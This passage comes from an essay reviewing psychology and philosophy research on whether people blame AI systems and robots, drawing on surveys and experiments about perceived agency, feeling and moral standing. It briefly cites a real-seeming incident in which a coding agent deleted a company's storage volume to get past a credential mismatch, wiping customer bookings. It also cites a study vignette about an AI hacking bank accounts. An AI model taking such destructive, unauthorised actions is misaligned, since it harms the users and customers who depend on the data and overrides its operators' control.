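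A strict retributivist could reply that this leaves no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but thinks an unsatisfied wish to punish still matters, because people may look for a scapegoat. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the retributive intuitions themselves, which bears on whether the wish deserves any weight. Even if that challenge succeeds, people will probably keep wanting culprits punished.

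The gap might also close if people are happy to punish machines. Danaher considers a scene from the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which the hotel owner Basil Fawlty beats his broken-down car with a branch. People who treat robots this way may satisfy their wish for retribution by imagining that the robots have humanlike faculties. Danaher replies that they would only be tricking themselves, and that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame that belongs to the manufacturers.

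Basil is also a problem for the whole-mind account, since he presumably doesn't believe that the car can feel the branch. Its defenders can say that he is only venting his anger, but then they have to explain why anger at a coding agent should count as blame. Danaher suspects that people will more often look to the makers, and that blaming the robot will leave them unsatisfied. He doesn't predict that they will refrain from blaming it. His argument therefore gives more support to the idea that blaming a machine is unsatisfying than to the idea that people will give it a low blame rating.

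### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues distinguish anger from blame. People can be angry about the weather, or angry without knowing why, but someone who blames a person should be able to give a reason. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the theory, communities demand such reasons because blame can harm everyone involved. On this view, Baude's "WTF!!!!" may have expressed anger without blaming Claude.

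The theory centres on the path model, a sequence of judgements that usually leads to blame. It begins when someone notices that an event has violated a norm. They then look for an agent, a person or group, who caused it. If a storm scratched a car, for example, they may be upset, but there is nobody to blame. If they find an agent, they consider whether the agent acted intentionally, and the answer determines what they consider next.

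When people judge an intentional act, they consider the agent's reasons. Self-defence can justify hurting someone, while wanting money for drugs makes a theft look worse. When an event is unintentional, people consider whether the agent should have prevented it and whether the agent could have, which means being able to foresee it as well as physically stop it. Suppose Jesse mentions at a party how healthy his 80-year-old father is, and this upsets Gina, whose own 80-year-old father has just died. Jesse spoke on purpose and his words caused her sadness, but he didn't know about her father and couldn't have prevented her reaction, so most people would not blame him.

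Something that causes harm is a candidate for blame only if a norm applies to it because of its role or identity, and only if it can understand and remember norms and change its behaviour accordingly. An infant doesn't meet these conditions, but someone who has watched a coding agent follow instructions and correct its work might think the agent does. The conditions don't explicitly include the ability to feel pain or pleasure, but the whole-mind account could still apply, because someone might think that understanding a norm against harm requires knowing what harm feels like.

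The main support for the order of the steps comes from studies about people. In one, Guglielmo and Malle described norm violations and let participants ask any question. Participants who knew only about the event mostly asked what had caused it. Those who knew that an agent had caused it asked whether the agent had meant to, and those who knew the agent had acted intentionally asked about the agent's reasons. In another, the researchers offered different kinds of information, and participants accepted the predicted kinds fastest and most often, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

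Monroe and Malle tested the model's split between intentional and accidental acts with examples such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident. Participants changed their judgements more slowly when they learned Eric's reasons than when they learned whether he could have prevented the injury. This fits the idea that new information about reasons makes people reconsider whether the act was intentional. The researchers who proposed the model ran all of these studies, which show how people think through a human's offence but not whether they would start the same process for a machine.

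Critics of this sequence argue that blame can come earlier. In a study by the psychologist Mark Alicke, participants judged a speeding driver more responsible for causing an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying home to hide a present for his parents. Alicke concluded that people's dislike of the driver had distorted their judgement of what caused the crash. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have reasonably assumed that the man with the cocaine was driving more carelessly. The study didn't measure that assumption, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

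*A Theory of Blame* also drew critical replies. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* argues that judgements of blame and cause may repeatedly influence each other. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that cases they have studied may be exceptions to standard models of blame. These objections affect how to read studies of AI. For example, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks bank accounts. Participants rate both the user and the AI on cause, foreseeability and blame. If people who see the AI as the main cause also blame it most, it could be that judging the AI to be the cause led them to blame it, or that they were already hostile to the AI and exaggerated its part.

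### The deleted database under three accounts

How the path model applies to PocketOS depends on which event people are judging. The agent deleted the storage volume on purpose, if it does anything on purpose, apparently to get past a credential mismatch. But it doesn't seem to have intended for customers to lose their bookings, so blame for that loss depends on obligation and capacity. Someone who thinks the agent should have checked what the volume held, and could have, will blame it.

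The same test applies to Railway, PocketOS and the agent's makers. Malle and colleagues give the example of an owner who lets a pit bull roam in a park, where it bites a child. People blame the owner because he should have kept the dog on a leash and could have. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the path model similarly in a study of AI harms that includes a case of data loss. They turn causality, intent, obligation and capacity into yes-or-no questions about the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. They leave out reasons because all their cases are accidents.

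People don't always blame someone much less when another person is also at fault. Malle and colleagues discuss an older experiment about a prankster who wants to hide a woman's ring in a shampoo bottle. When the prankster accidentally lost the ring down the drain, participants rated his or her blame at 7.9 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. The rating was 5.6 when someone else deliberately flushed the ring away, but 7.2 when the other person did so by accident and the prankster could have foreseen it. Malle and colleagues' explanation is that people expect a prankster to guard against a foreseeable accident, but not against someone else's deliberate act.

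The table shows what each account predicts if researchers describe the coding agent as more autonomous, describe it as able to suffer, or make another culprit easy to find. Nobody has derived all of these predictions for this case, so some entries are inferences from the general theories.

| Account | Agent more autonomous | Agent able to suffer | Another culprit easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typecasting | Blame rises; sympathy falls | Blame falls; sympathy rises | Blame falls; sympathy may rise if the agent seems able to feel |
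| Whole-mind | Blame rises, but less if the agent seems unfeeling; sympathy changes little | Blame rises; sympathy rises | Blame falls, especially if the agent seems unfeeling and the other culprit is human; sympathy changes little |
| Cause-and-duty | Blame rises if the agent seems better able to prevent harm; no prediction for sympathy | Blame stays the same; no prediction for sympathy | Blame falls if the other party's role reduces what the agent caused or could have prevented; no prediction for sympathy |

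The three accounts disagree most clearly about how blame changes when the agent seems able to suffer. Typecasting predicts less blame, the whole-mind account predicts more, and the cause-and-duty account (the path model) predicts no change. All three can explain why people blame a more autonomous machine more, so that result alone would not favour any of them. Finding that people feel sorrier for a machine that can suffer would also do little to distinguish them. Typecasting and the whole-mind account both predict this, and the path model is compatible with it because it is a theory of blame, not sympathy.

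Only typecasting predicts that greater autonomy will reduce sympathy. Under the other two accounts, people can see the agent as more capable without feeling less sorry for it.

All three accounts also predict that people may blame the coding agent less when someone or something else is at fault, but changing who or what that is could help distinguish two of them. Suppose half the participants read that a careless engineer had left the token in the file, and the other half read that a second AI system had left it there, with the same duties and the same chance to prevent the loss. The whole-mind account predicts that the engineer will draw more blame away from the coding agent than the second AI would, because an engineer can feel guilty and suffer a penalty, while the cause-and-duty account predicts little difference.

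Testing the effect of suffering is harder than the table suggests, because describing an agent's feelings may change other beliefs about it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) predicts that prompting people to think of AI as autonomous or as sentient will increase how much mind they perceive in it. If participants conclude that an agent that can suffer also understands rules better, they may blame it more for reasons consistent with the path model. Researchers would therefore need to check whether the description changed perceived understanding. If blame did not change, the result would also be ambiguous, since typecasting could lower blame while a whole-mind effect raised it by about as much.

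The wording of the questions matters too. Malle and colleagues avoid the word "responsible" because people use it to mean several things, including causing an event, having a duty and deserving blame. A participant might call the agent highly responsible for the deletion but mean only that it issued the command.

The whole-mind and cause-and-duty accounts may also both be right, but about different responses. The path model explains how someone judges that an agent is to blame, while the philosophers' arguments about guilt and penalties mostly concern what follows that judgement. Semler partly combines the two, arguing that moral agency doesn't require consciousness and that current AI systems lack moral agency for other reasons. But Semler also argues that people couldn't hold an unconscious moral agent responsible in all the ways they hold one another responsible. If ordinary people think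 like this, telling them that the PocketOS agent can suffer might barely change their blame ratings but make them more interested in having it apologize or be punished. A study that measured only blame would miss that effect.

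## How much agency and feeling people see in machines

Moral typecasting predicts blame without pity for machines only if people see machines as able to act but not to feel. So far the evidence for that premise comes from one robot, Kismet, which respondents in 2007 saw as an agent with little capacity to feel. Newer ratings of real products support part of the premise. People see more agency than feeling in machines, but not much of either.

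### Fourteen machines on four scales

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States about 26 entities. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, to match the country by age, sex and ethnicity, and excluded another 133 who failed attention checks. Fourteen of the entities were AI systems, including ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, the mental-health chatbot Wysa, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the Roomba robot vacuum, the robot puppy Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car. Two were game-playing programs: AlphaZero, which plays chess and similar board games, and Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a strategy game of negotiation. AgentGPT, which breaks a goal into subtasks and carries them out, most resembled the coding agent at PocketOS. The other twelve included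 an adult human, a toddler, five animals, a corporation, a river and a rock.

Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered eight questions about each one from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). The agency questions were about making plans and exercising self-control, and the experience questions were about physical or emotional pain and pleasure. For moral agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. Each of the four scores was the average of two answers.

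| Measure | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest-rated other entity | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

The lowest agency score for any machine was higher than the highest experience score, which strongly supports the claim that people see more agency than feeling in machines. But no machine reached 40 for agency, while the adult human scored almost 94, so calling the machines high in agency would be misleading. Participants saw corporations, by contrast, as high in agency and low in experience.

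People rated the chatbots ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa in the middle of the machines on agency, below Cicero, AlphaZero, Sophia and the Tesla. On experience, neither ChatGPT nor AgentGPT differed significantly from a rock or a hard drive. Replika scored slightly higher, which Ladak and colleagues attributed to its emotional expressiveness.

Comparisons with animals are less informative than these averages. According to the paper's abstract, people place machines between inanimate objects and ants on agency, but in the results several machines are level with a chicken, and Cicero doesn't differ significantly from a human toddler. This discrepancy arises partly because participants gave the ant more agency than the chicken. The ant was described as building nests and finding food, and the chicken as laying eggs, so participants may have been rating the descriptions as much as the animals. The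 same could be true of Cicero, which was described as negotiating, cooperating and deceiving well enough to compete with the best human players. Many participants were unfamiliar with some of the machines and had little other information about them.

The machines scored higher on the moral measures than on the mental ones, and they ranked in a different order. People rated Cicero highest in agency, but they rated only Roomba and AlphaZero below it in moral agency. They saw less moral agency in AgentGPT than in Wysa, a chatbot with a cartoon penguin avatar.

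Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the harm each machine could do. A car can kill someone and a mental-health chatbot can make a vulnerable user worse, but a program that plays the board game Diplomacy can do little harm. They also suggest that people may hold the machine responsible when it is unclear which human is, or may simply dislike machines making moral decisions. They did not test any of these explanations.

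The wording of the questions may also help explain why the Tesla ranked highest. When people are asked how wrong it would be for a car to harm a person, they might think mainly about how bad the injury would be. And when they say the car should be held responsible, they may really mean Tesla. The researchers admit that two questions can't fully separate a machine from its owners and makers, but based on a supplementary analysis, they think this confusion is unlikely to explain their findings.

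### How perceived mind goes with moral standing

To see whether people who find more mind in a machine also give it more moral standing, Ladak and colleagues fitted two regression equations to the ratings of the 14 machines. With A for agency and E for experience, they are:

moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28A + 0.26E

moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20A + 0.43E

The equations also account for some participants giving higher ratings in general and some machines receiving higher ratings in general. Suppose two otherwise similar participants give the same chatbot the same rating for agency, but one gives it 10 for experience and the other gives it 30. The equations predict that the second participant's rating will be 5.2 points higher for moral agency (20 × 0.26) and 8.6 points higher for moral patiency (20 × 0.43). If their ratings differed by 20 points for agency instead, the predicted differences would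 be 5.6 points for moral agency and 4.0 for moral patiency.

All of these differences are positive. Participants who saw more feeling in a machine did not think it less able to do wrong, and those who saw more planning in it did not think it less deserving of concern. On the rotated map, participants' ratings seem to have varied more in overall mind than in the balance between agency and experience.

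The researchers also fitted equations to all 26 entities at once, letting the links differ between machines and everything else. This table shows what 20 extra points on each mental measure go with in both analyses:

| Whose ratings | 20 more points of | Moral agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, analysed alone | Agency | +5.6 | +4.0 |
| Machines, analysed alone | Experience | +5.2 | +8.6 |
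| Machines, analysed with the rest | Agency | +7.2 | +5.0 |
| Machines, analysed with the rest | Experience | +2.0 | +10.4 |
| People, animals and other non-AI entities | Agency | +8.4 | +2.6 |
| People, animals and other non-AI entities | Experience | −0.2 | +8.6 |

Once agency is taken into account, experience is linked with moral agency for machines, as we would expect from the whole-mind account, but has practically no link with it for the non-AI entities. I would not rely on the link for machines much, because its size depends heavily on the analysis. It is 0.26 when the machines are analyzed alone and about 0.10 when the other entities are included, which reduces 5.2 points to 2.0.

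Perceived agency and experience together also explain little of the variation in moral ratings, about 11% for moral agency and 18% for moral patiency. An imaginary machine with Cicero's agency and Jennie's experience would have a predicted moral agency only about 8 points higher than a machine rated lowest on both, but the Tesla scored 31 points higher than the Roomba. Jennie's agency and experience predict a moral patiency of 28.8, but participants gave it 35.9. Having a body may explain some of the difference, since the four machines with the most moral patiency (Jennie, Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the Tesla) all have one.

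These associations could arise in several ways. Someone who feels protective towards a robot puppy may then credit it with feelings to make sense of that reaction. Participants also answered all eight questions about a machine on one page, so a generally favourable or unfavourable impression could have pushed every answer in the same direction. That would produce positive associations even if agency and experience had no effect on moral judgement, and it could hide a small negative association of the kind typecasting predicts.

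The order of the machines also fits typecasting poorly. The Tesla ranked first for moral agency and fourth for moral patiency, and Roomba ranked last for both. However, none of the descriptions said that a machine had harmed or helped anyone, and on Gray and Wegner's account, typecasting starts with a good or bad deed. The ratings therefore mainly count against the simpler idea that people see any possible wrongdoer as an unlikely victim, even before it has done anything.

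### One dimension or five

Researchers disagree about whether agency and experience are the right measures. Ladak and colleagues note that others have replicated this two-dimensional structure for robots, but they also cite models with one dimension (Kallie Tzelios and colleagues), three (Kara Weisman and colleagues) and five (Bertram Malle).

People rated Jennie lowest of the 14 machines on agency and highest on experience, while they rated Cicero highest on agency and significantly lower than Jennie on experience. If they ranked minds on a single scale, machines rated higher on agency should generally be rated higher on experience too. Such a scale may work for most familiar things, since an adult human is near the top on both and a rock is near the bottom on both, but it would be a poor guide to how people see machines.

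Weisman's division into body, heart and mind affects how to interpret the low experience scores. The two experience questions asked about "physical or emotional" pain and pleasure, so a participant who thought Replika could feel emotional but not physical pain had to give one rating for both. A machine could therefore score low because it has no body, even if some people thought it could feel guilt, which matters more to the whole-mind account than physical pain does.

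Agency may also need to be divided, because planning and self-control are weak evidence of whether a machine can understand a rule, which the path model requires of a candidate for blame. Ladak and colleagues found that their eight questions fitted four separate measures better than one or two. But they had chosen two questions for each measure in advance, and such a test can't reveal a mental capacity that none of the questions covers.

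### Belief that AI already feels

A low average doesn't show how many people think machines feel anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by asking for probabilities. Its May 2024 survey covered 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. It defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perception, pleasure and pain.

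The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 1%. The averages were much higher, about 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave high estimates. A few high answers can also raise the average in ratings of feeling. Roomba's average of 4.86 could come from everyone rating it about 5, or from one participant in twenty rating it nearly 100 and the rest rating it zero. Zeros seem to be common, since 66% of participants in a 2026 mock-juror study rated an AI at zero on both experience questions.

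The public's median estimate rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, and the researchers' rose to 25% and 70%. The public gave a higher median chance that it would never happen, at 25% compared with the researchers' 10%.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%. Asked to imagine being confident that a system had such experience, strong majorities thought it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. Support for protecting its welfare was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. The researchers did not ask about the duties of an equally capable machine without feelings, so the answers don't show whether feeling makes people more willing to hold a machine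 accountable.

Other surveys give figures from about 10% to two-thirds, largely because they ask different things. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported a nationally representative US survey in which, according to Ladak and colleagues, 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient and 20% thought at least some existing AI was. Futurism reported that two-thirds of people in a study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming seemed to believe ChatGPT was conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes this study more cautiously, saying that a majority would attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has a one-in-twenty chance of being conscious belongs to that majority, but would probably answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

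Views also vary by region. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* draws on the organization's surveys of participants from more than 70 countries. Agreement that AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness was 93–100% in Arabic-speaking regions but 19–22% in southern Europe. Most of the other figures here come from the United States, and there is little reason to assume that they hold elsewhere.

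### Whether the ratings have risen

TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. This wider use may lead people to see more mind in machines. Ladak and colleagues describe a study by Oliver Jacobs and colleagues in which people saw more agency and more experience in ChatGPT after reading its answers to three short prompts. In Ladak and colleagues' own data, people more familiar with AI rated machines slightly higher on moral patiency, but not reliably higher on moral agency. Familiarity may not be the cause, because people who like machines may also seek them out.

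The best evidence of change over time comes from a repeated US survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to digital minds. About 18% of respondents in 2021 thought that sentient AI already existed, compared with 20% in 2023, the figure Anthis and colleagues reported. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, says perceptions of mind and moral concern rose significantly between the two waves. Even so, a change of about two percentage points is small for a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but Pauketat's summary gives no results from it. CIP says perceived consciousness is increasing but gives no earlier figures for comparison.

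Answers to surveys about "AI" in general can also shift because people picture a different technology. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of US adults said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind, while 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. Since Ladak's participants saw more feeling in a robot puppy than in ChatGPT, ratings of feeling in "AI" could fall as more people think of chatbots instead of robots, even if nobody changed their mind about either. Pew had not asked the question before, so we can't tell how common each picture was in 2021.

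Polls from the summer of 2026 suggest that many people are impressed by what AI can do without wanting to treat it as more than a tool. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), 33% thought AI was better than humans at questions requiring complex reasoning and 28% thought it was worse. These answers are about ability rather than agency, since even a calculator is better than most people at long division. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Support for eligibility was 21% among those aged 18 to 29. But the question was about rights, and someone could think that a machine feels pain and still oppose giving it legal rights.

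These findings don't show how ratings have changed since AI agents began working in people's files and databases. Dreksler and colleagues found one reason ratings might have changed. A majority of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no task on the list for which a majority of researchers thought so. As machines do more of this work, people who hold that view will have to decide either that the machines feel something or that the work never required feeling.

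### Ratings and reactions

Someone can rate a chatbot's capacity for pain at zero and still apologise to it. Psychologists distinguish explicit measures, such as ratings on a slider, from implicit ones, such as reaction times or hesitation before harming something, which people find harder to control. The surveys above all use explicit measures, and there are reasons to doubt that these capture everything people feel about machines.

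People have long tended to see mental faculties in even simple computers. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) recounts how a 1960s chatbot called ELIZA impressed users by imitating a talk therapist with a few simple rules. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later named this tendency the "ELIZA effect". A related line of research, known as "computers are social actors", holds that people respond to computers socially. But social behaviour is weak evidence that people believe a computer has a mind, because they may thank a chatbot out of habit.

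*AI and Consciousness* distinguishes an explicit belief that a system is conscious from a vague feeling that there is a mind behind the scenes. CIP's surveys come closer to measuring the feeling. In them, 36.3% of people said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This is well above the share of Americans who call existing AI sentient, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because the samples differ and CIP's figure may include people who felt understood by a chatbot but never thought it conscious.

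CIP also reports that 27.6% of people would rely on effective emotional support from an AI even if they knew it wasn't "genuine", so some people can apparently take comfort from a machine while denying that it cares. It adds that users' stated preferences do not reliably predict whether they attribute consciousness to AI. This is a reason to be careful about asking users what they want, but it isn't yet evidence of a gap between explicit and implicit responses, because people stated both their preferences and their views on AI consciousness in words.

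In a proper test, researchers would ask people to rate a machine's feelings and then have the same people do something that might reveal a different view, such as switching it off while it pleads with them. If people who rated its feelings at zero hesitated as long as everyone else, the ratings would be a poor guide to sympathy. But people might also hesitate out of politeness or worry about breaking an expensive robot, so researchers would need to compare the pleading machine with an equally expensive one that stayed silent.

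## Whether perceived agency or perceived feeling increases blame

Ladak and colleagues found that people who see more feeling in a machine also tend to think it more capable of doing wrong, but none of the machines in their survey had hurt anybody. In experiments on blame, participants read about a machine that does harm, such as impaling a factory worker or showing violent cartoons to a toddler. Typecasting predicts that participants will blame the machine less if it seems able to feel. The whole-mind account predicts more blame, and the cause-and-duty account predicts no difference.

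Some researchers only check whether people who see more mind in a machine also blame it more. Others manipulate perceived mind by randomly assigning some people to read about a more capable or more humanlike machine. If the groups differ in blame by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

### Blame and the capacity to choose

Brown University (2014) describes two experiments by Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle on what people think an offender must have to deserve blame. In the first, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five characters: a normal human, an "akratic" human whose thoughts couldn't control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, and an advanced robot. The character broke seven rules of varying seriousness. Volunteers rated how much blame each act deserved, and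 then whether the character had a soul and abilities such as choosing and forming intentions.

Participants blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the akratic human and the robot least. The best predictors of blame were the ability to make intentional choices and freedom from other people's control. In the second experiment, 68% of the 124 new volunteers said they believed in souls, but whether volunteers thought a character had a soul made no difference to how much they blamed it.

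The akratic man is the most useful character for comparing the three accounts. Volunteers presumably thought he could feel pain and guilt like anyone else, but they still blamed him little, so feelings without control don't seem to be enough for blame. The experiments can't show whether control without feelings is enough. The cyborg could choose, but it had a human brain, so volunteers could easily assume it had feelings too. No character clearly had free choice but no feelings, which is roughly how someone might see the coding agent at PocketOS.

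### The same accident with a robot or a machine

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, came closer to that case by changing only what the machine was called. Their first study used 24 short accident reports. In one, a metal rod on a production line impaled a worker who was repairing a conveyor belt. Some participants read that the rod was being moved by "an autonomous fabrication robot", and others read "a fabrication machine". Each of the 145 participants read eight reports, four about robots and four about machines, and answered questions on seven-point scales.

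On average, participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher on agency than the machines and blamed the robots 0.29 points more. They blamed the human manager in charge of safety about equally in both versions. These differences are small, but the versions differed by only a word or two.

Dawtry and Callan also estimated how much of the extra blame came from the extra agency. Each additional point of perceived agency went with 0.57 points more blame, so the 0.27-point increase in agency accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.29-point increase in blame. The rest may have nothing to do with agency. The word "autonomous" may have suggested that nobody was operating the robot, which would make it look more like the cause of the accident. One of the three blame questions asked whether the robot had caused the accident, so this could raise its blame score even among people who didn't think it deserved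 more criticism.

The second study repeated the first with 143 new participants and four questions about feelings. Participants again rated robots higher than machines on agency (by 0.30 points) and blamed them more (by 0.35). But they gave robots and machines almost the same rating for experience, close to the bottom of the scale. When Dawtry and Callan put both dimensions into one equation, an extra point of agency went with 0.54 points more blame, and an extra point of experience with only 0.05 more.

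People gave robots extra blame without crediting them with extra feelings, which counts against a strong version of the whole-mind account but doesn't rule out a weaker one. The confidence interval for the effect of experience ran from −0.27 to 0.39, so an extra point of experience could increase blame nearly three-quarters as much as an extra point of agency, or could even reduce it. Nearly all the experience ratings were at the bottom of the scale, so there was too little variation to tell. Dawtry and Callan suggest that feelings might increase blame for machines that seem to have more of them.

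The third study manipulated agency more strongly. In it, 282 participants read about ABTAC, an armed humanoid robot. The more sophisticated version had state-of-the-art sensors that gave it a detailed picture of its surroundings, while the simpler version had cameras, microphones and motion sensors. The two versions also differed in how well they could recognise people, navigate and track targets, and in how much a human supervised them. Participants rated the more sophisticated robot at 4.24 for agency and the simpler one at 3.15, a difference of about one standard deviation.

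Participants learned only then that a commanding officer had ordered an operator to send the robot into a compound during a raid. The robot had fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a civilian girl had died. Participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more (3.53 against 2.95, or a third of a standard deviation). Blame for the officer and the operator barely changed, and at about 5 it was well above the robot's in both versions.

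Since participants rated the robot's agency before anybody died, their blame can't have influenced those ratings. However, a robot with better sensors is also better at telling a girl from a terrorist. The path model predicts that people will blame it more because it was better able to prevent her death, whether or not they think it has a richer mind. The experiment shows that a more capable robot gets more blame, which all three accounts predict.

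The answers about ABTAC also suggest that people use "morally responsible" and "blameworthy" differently for robots than for humans. Dawtry and Callan averaged the answers to two questions, one about moral responsibility and one about blameworthiness. The two answers correlated at about .8 for the officer and the operator, but at only .44 for the robot. Some participants may have accepted one description of the robot and rejected the other, perhaps because "blameworthy" sounds more suitable for something that can take a rebuke.

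### Giving an AI a name and a hobby

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) used stories about AI, most of them taken from real scandals, such as a photo service that labelled African Americans as gorillas and an algorithm that put people of high status first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. In Study 1, 180 participants each read three of five such stories. They rated the AI's agency (whether it was aware, could plan and make intentional decisions) and its experience (whether it could feel emotions and had a personality). They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

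The AI received an average of 7.8% of the responsibility, compared with 40.5% for the programmer, 34.8% for the company and 16.9% for the government. Its share correlated with both perceived agency (.36) and perceived experience (.39). When Joo included both in one equation, an extra point of experience on the seven-point scale went with 4.1 percentage points more responsibility, while an extra point of agency went with 1.0.

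Here feeling seems to matter more than agency, which supports the whole-mind account. But the average rating for experience was 1.57, barely above the minimum of 1, so the result may depend heavily on a minority who gave higher ratings. Some of them may sincerely have believed that the AI had emotions, while others may just have answered less carefully. A participant who chose the middle of every scale and split responsibility evenly would give the AI a 4 for emotions and 25% of the responsibility, more than three times the average share. Everyone passed an attention check, but that doesn't rule out careless answers to the other questions.

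Joo therefore manipulated perceived mind in two experiments. In Study 2, 163 participants read the vaccine story. In the humanlike version, the AI was called Tay and was described as "a tall 30-year-old male" who enjoyed reading and hiking, liked coffee and had a dog. This time participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. In Study 3, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar, and participants again divided 100% of the blame among the parties.

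| Party | Study 2, plain AI | Study 2, humanlike AI | Study 3, plain AI | Study 3, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | not included | not included | 31.0% | 30.1% |

In both experiments, participants blamed the humanlike AI more, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The Study 3 result is fragile because its significance depends on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That test gave a p-value of .04, whereas a two-tailed test would give about .09. Joo had predicted the direction, so the one-tailed test is defensible.

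Joo also asked participants in Study 2 how much they liked, trusted and felt threatened by the AI. The humanlike description made no difference to any of these, so dislike probably doesn't explain why people blamed Tay more.

Neither experiment shows whether agency or feeling increased the blame, because the humanlike descriptions raised both perceived agency and perceived feeling. Participants in Study 3 read that Tony could "make intentional decisions", and intention is what people look for according to the cause-and-duty account. The wording of Study 2 causes a similar problem. In the humanlike version, Tay "determined the order" in which staff would get the vaccine, while in the plain version the program "was used to determine the order". Participants who read the plain version could have concluded that somebody else was using the program and was therefore more responsible.

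### Blame for the company

Joo expected that people who blamed the AI more would blame someone else less, but didn't predict whom. In Study 3 it was the company, whose share of the blame fell by about six percentage points. Joo suggests that companies are opaque enough to escape blame, whereas programmers are too closely involved in what an AI can do to claim that it acted alone. In Study 1, the company's share was also lower, by about three points for each extra point of perceived mind.

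In both of these studies, though, the shares had to total 100%, so giving Tony four more points meant taking four from other parties. In Study 2, participants could rate each party freely, and they blamed the company slightly more when the AI was humanlike, although that difference could be chance. The drop in Study 3 is also only just significant on a one-tailed test (p = .045), and it was found by checking four other parties.

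A person who has to divide 100% of the blame between an AI and a company may lower the company's share without thinking any better of the company. If she decides that the AI was also at fault, she has to take its share from the company's, which makes it look as though she thinks the company did less wrong. On separate scales, she could raise the AI's rating and leave the company's alone. Joo acknowledges that the result depends on the method and calls it only an initial sign of scapegoating. Even with the humanlike Tony, participants gave the company more than twice as much responsibility as the AI.

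### Changing agency and feeling separately

To find out which dimension matters, researchers need to vary one while keeping the other constant. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) did this with a character called Alice. The 625 participants in the UK read that Alice was either a human or one of four machines, which combined high or low agency with high or low experience. The descriptions of the machines differed by only a few words. Participants then judged nine acts by Alice, such as digging up a grave without noticing it, plagiarising song lyrics, and injuring a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a falling tree.

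Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each act was. The researchers then estimated how the wrongness rating (W) depended on the ratings of harm (H) and intention (I), all on scales from 0 to 1. After they had dropped the terms that were not reliable, they had these equations:

low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

high-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

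human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

The HI term means that harm and intention count for more when they occur together. The equations give the following predictions for three kinds of act:

| Act | Low-agency machine | High-agency machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very harmful accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.578 | 0.413 | 0.365 |
| Very harmful and fully intended (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.963 |
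| Median ratings in the study (H = 0.4, I = 0.2) | 0.394 | 0.353 | 0.335 |

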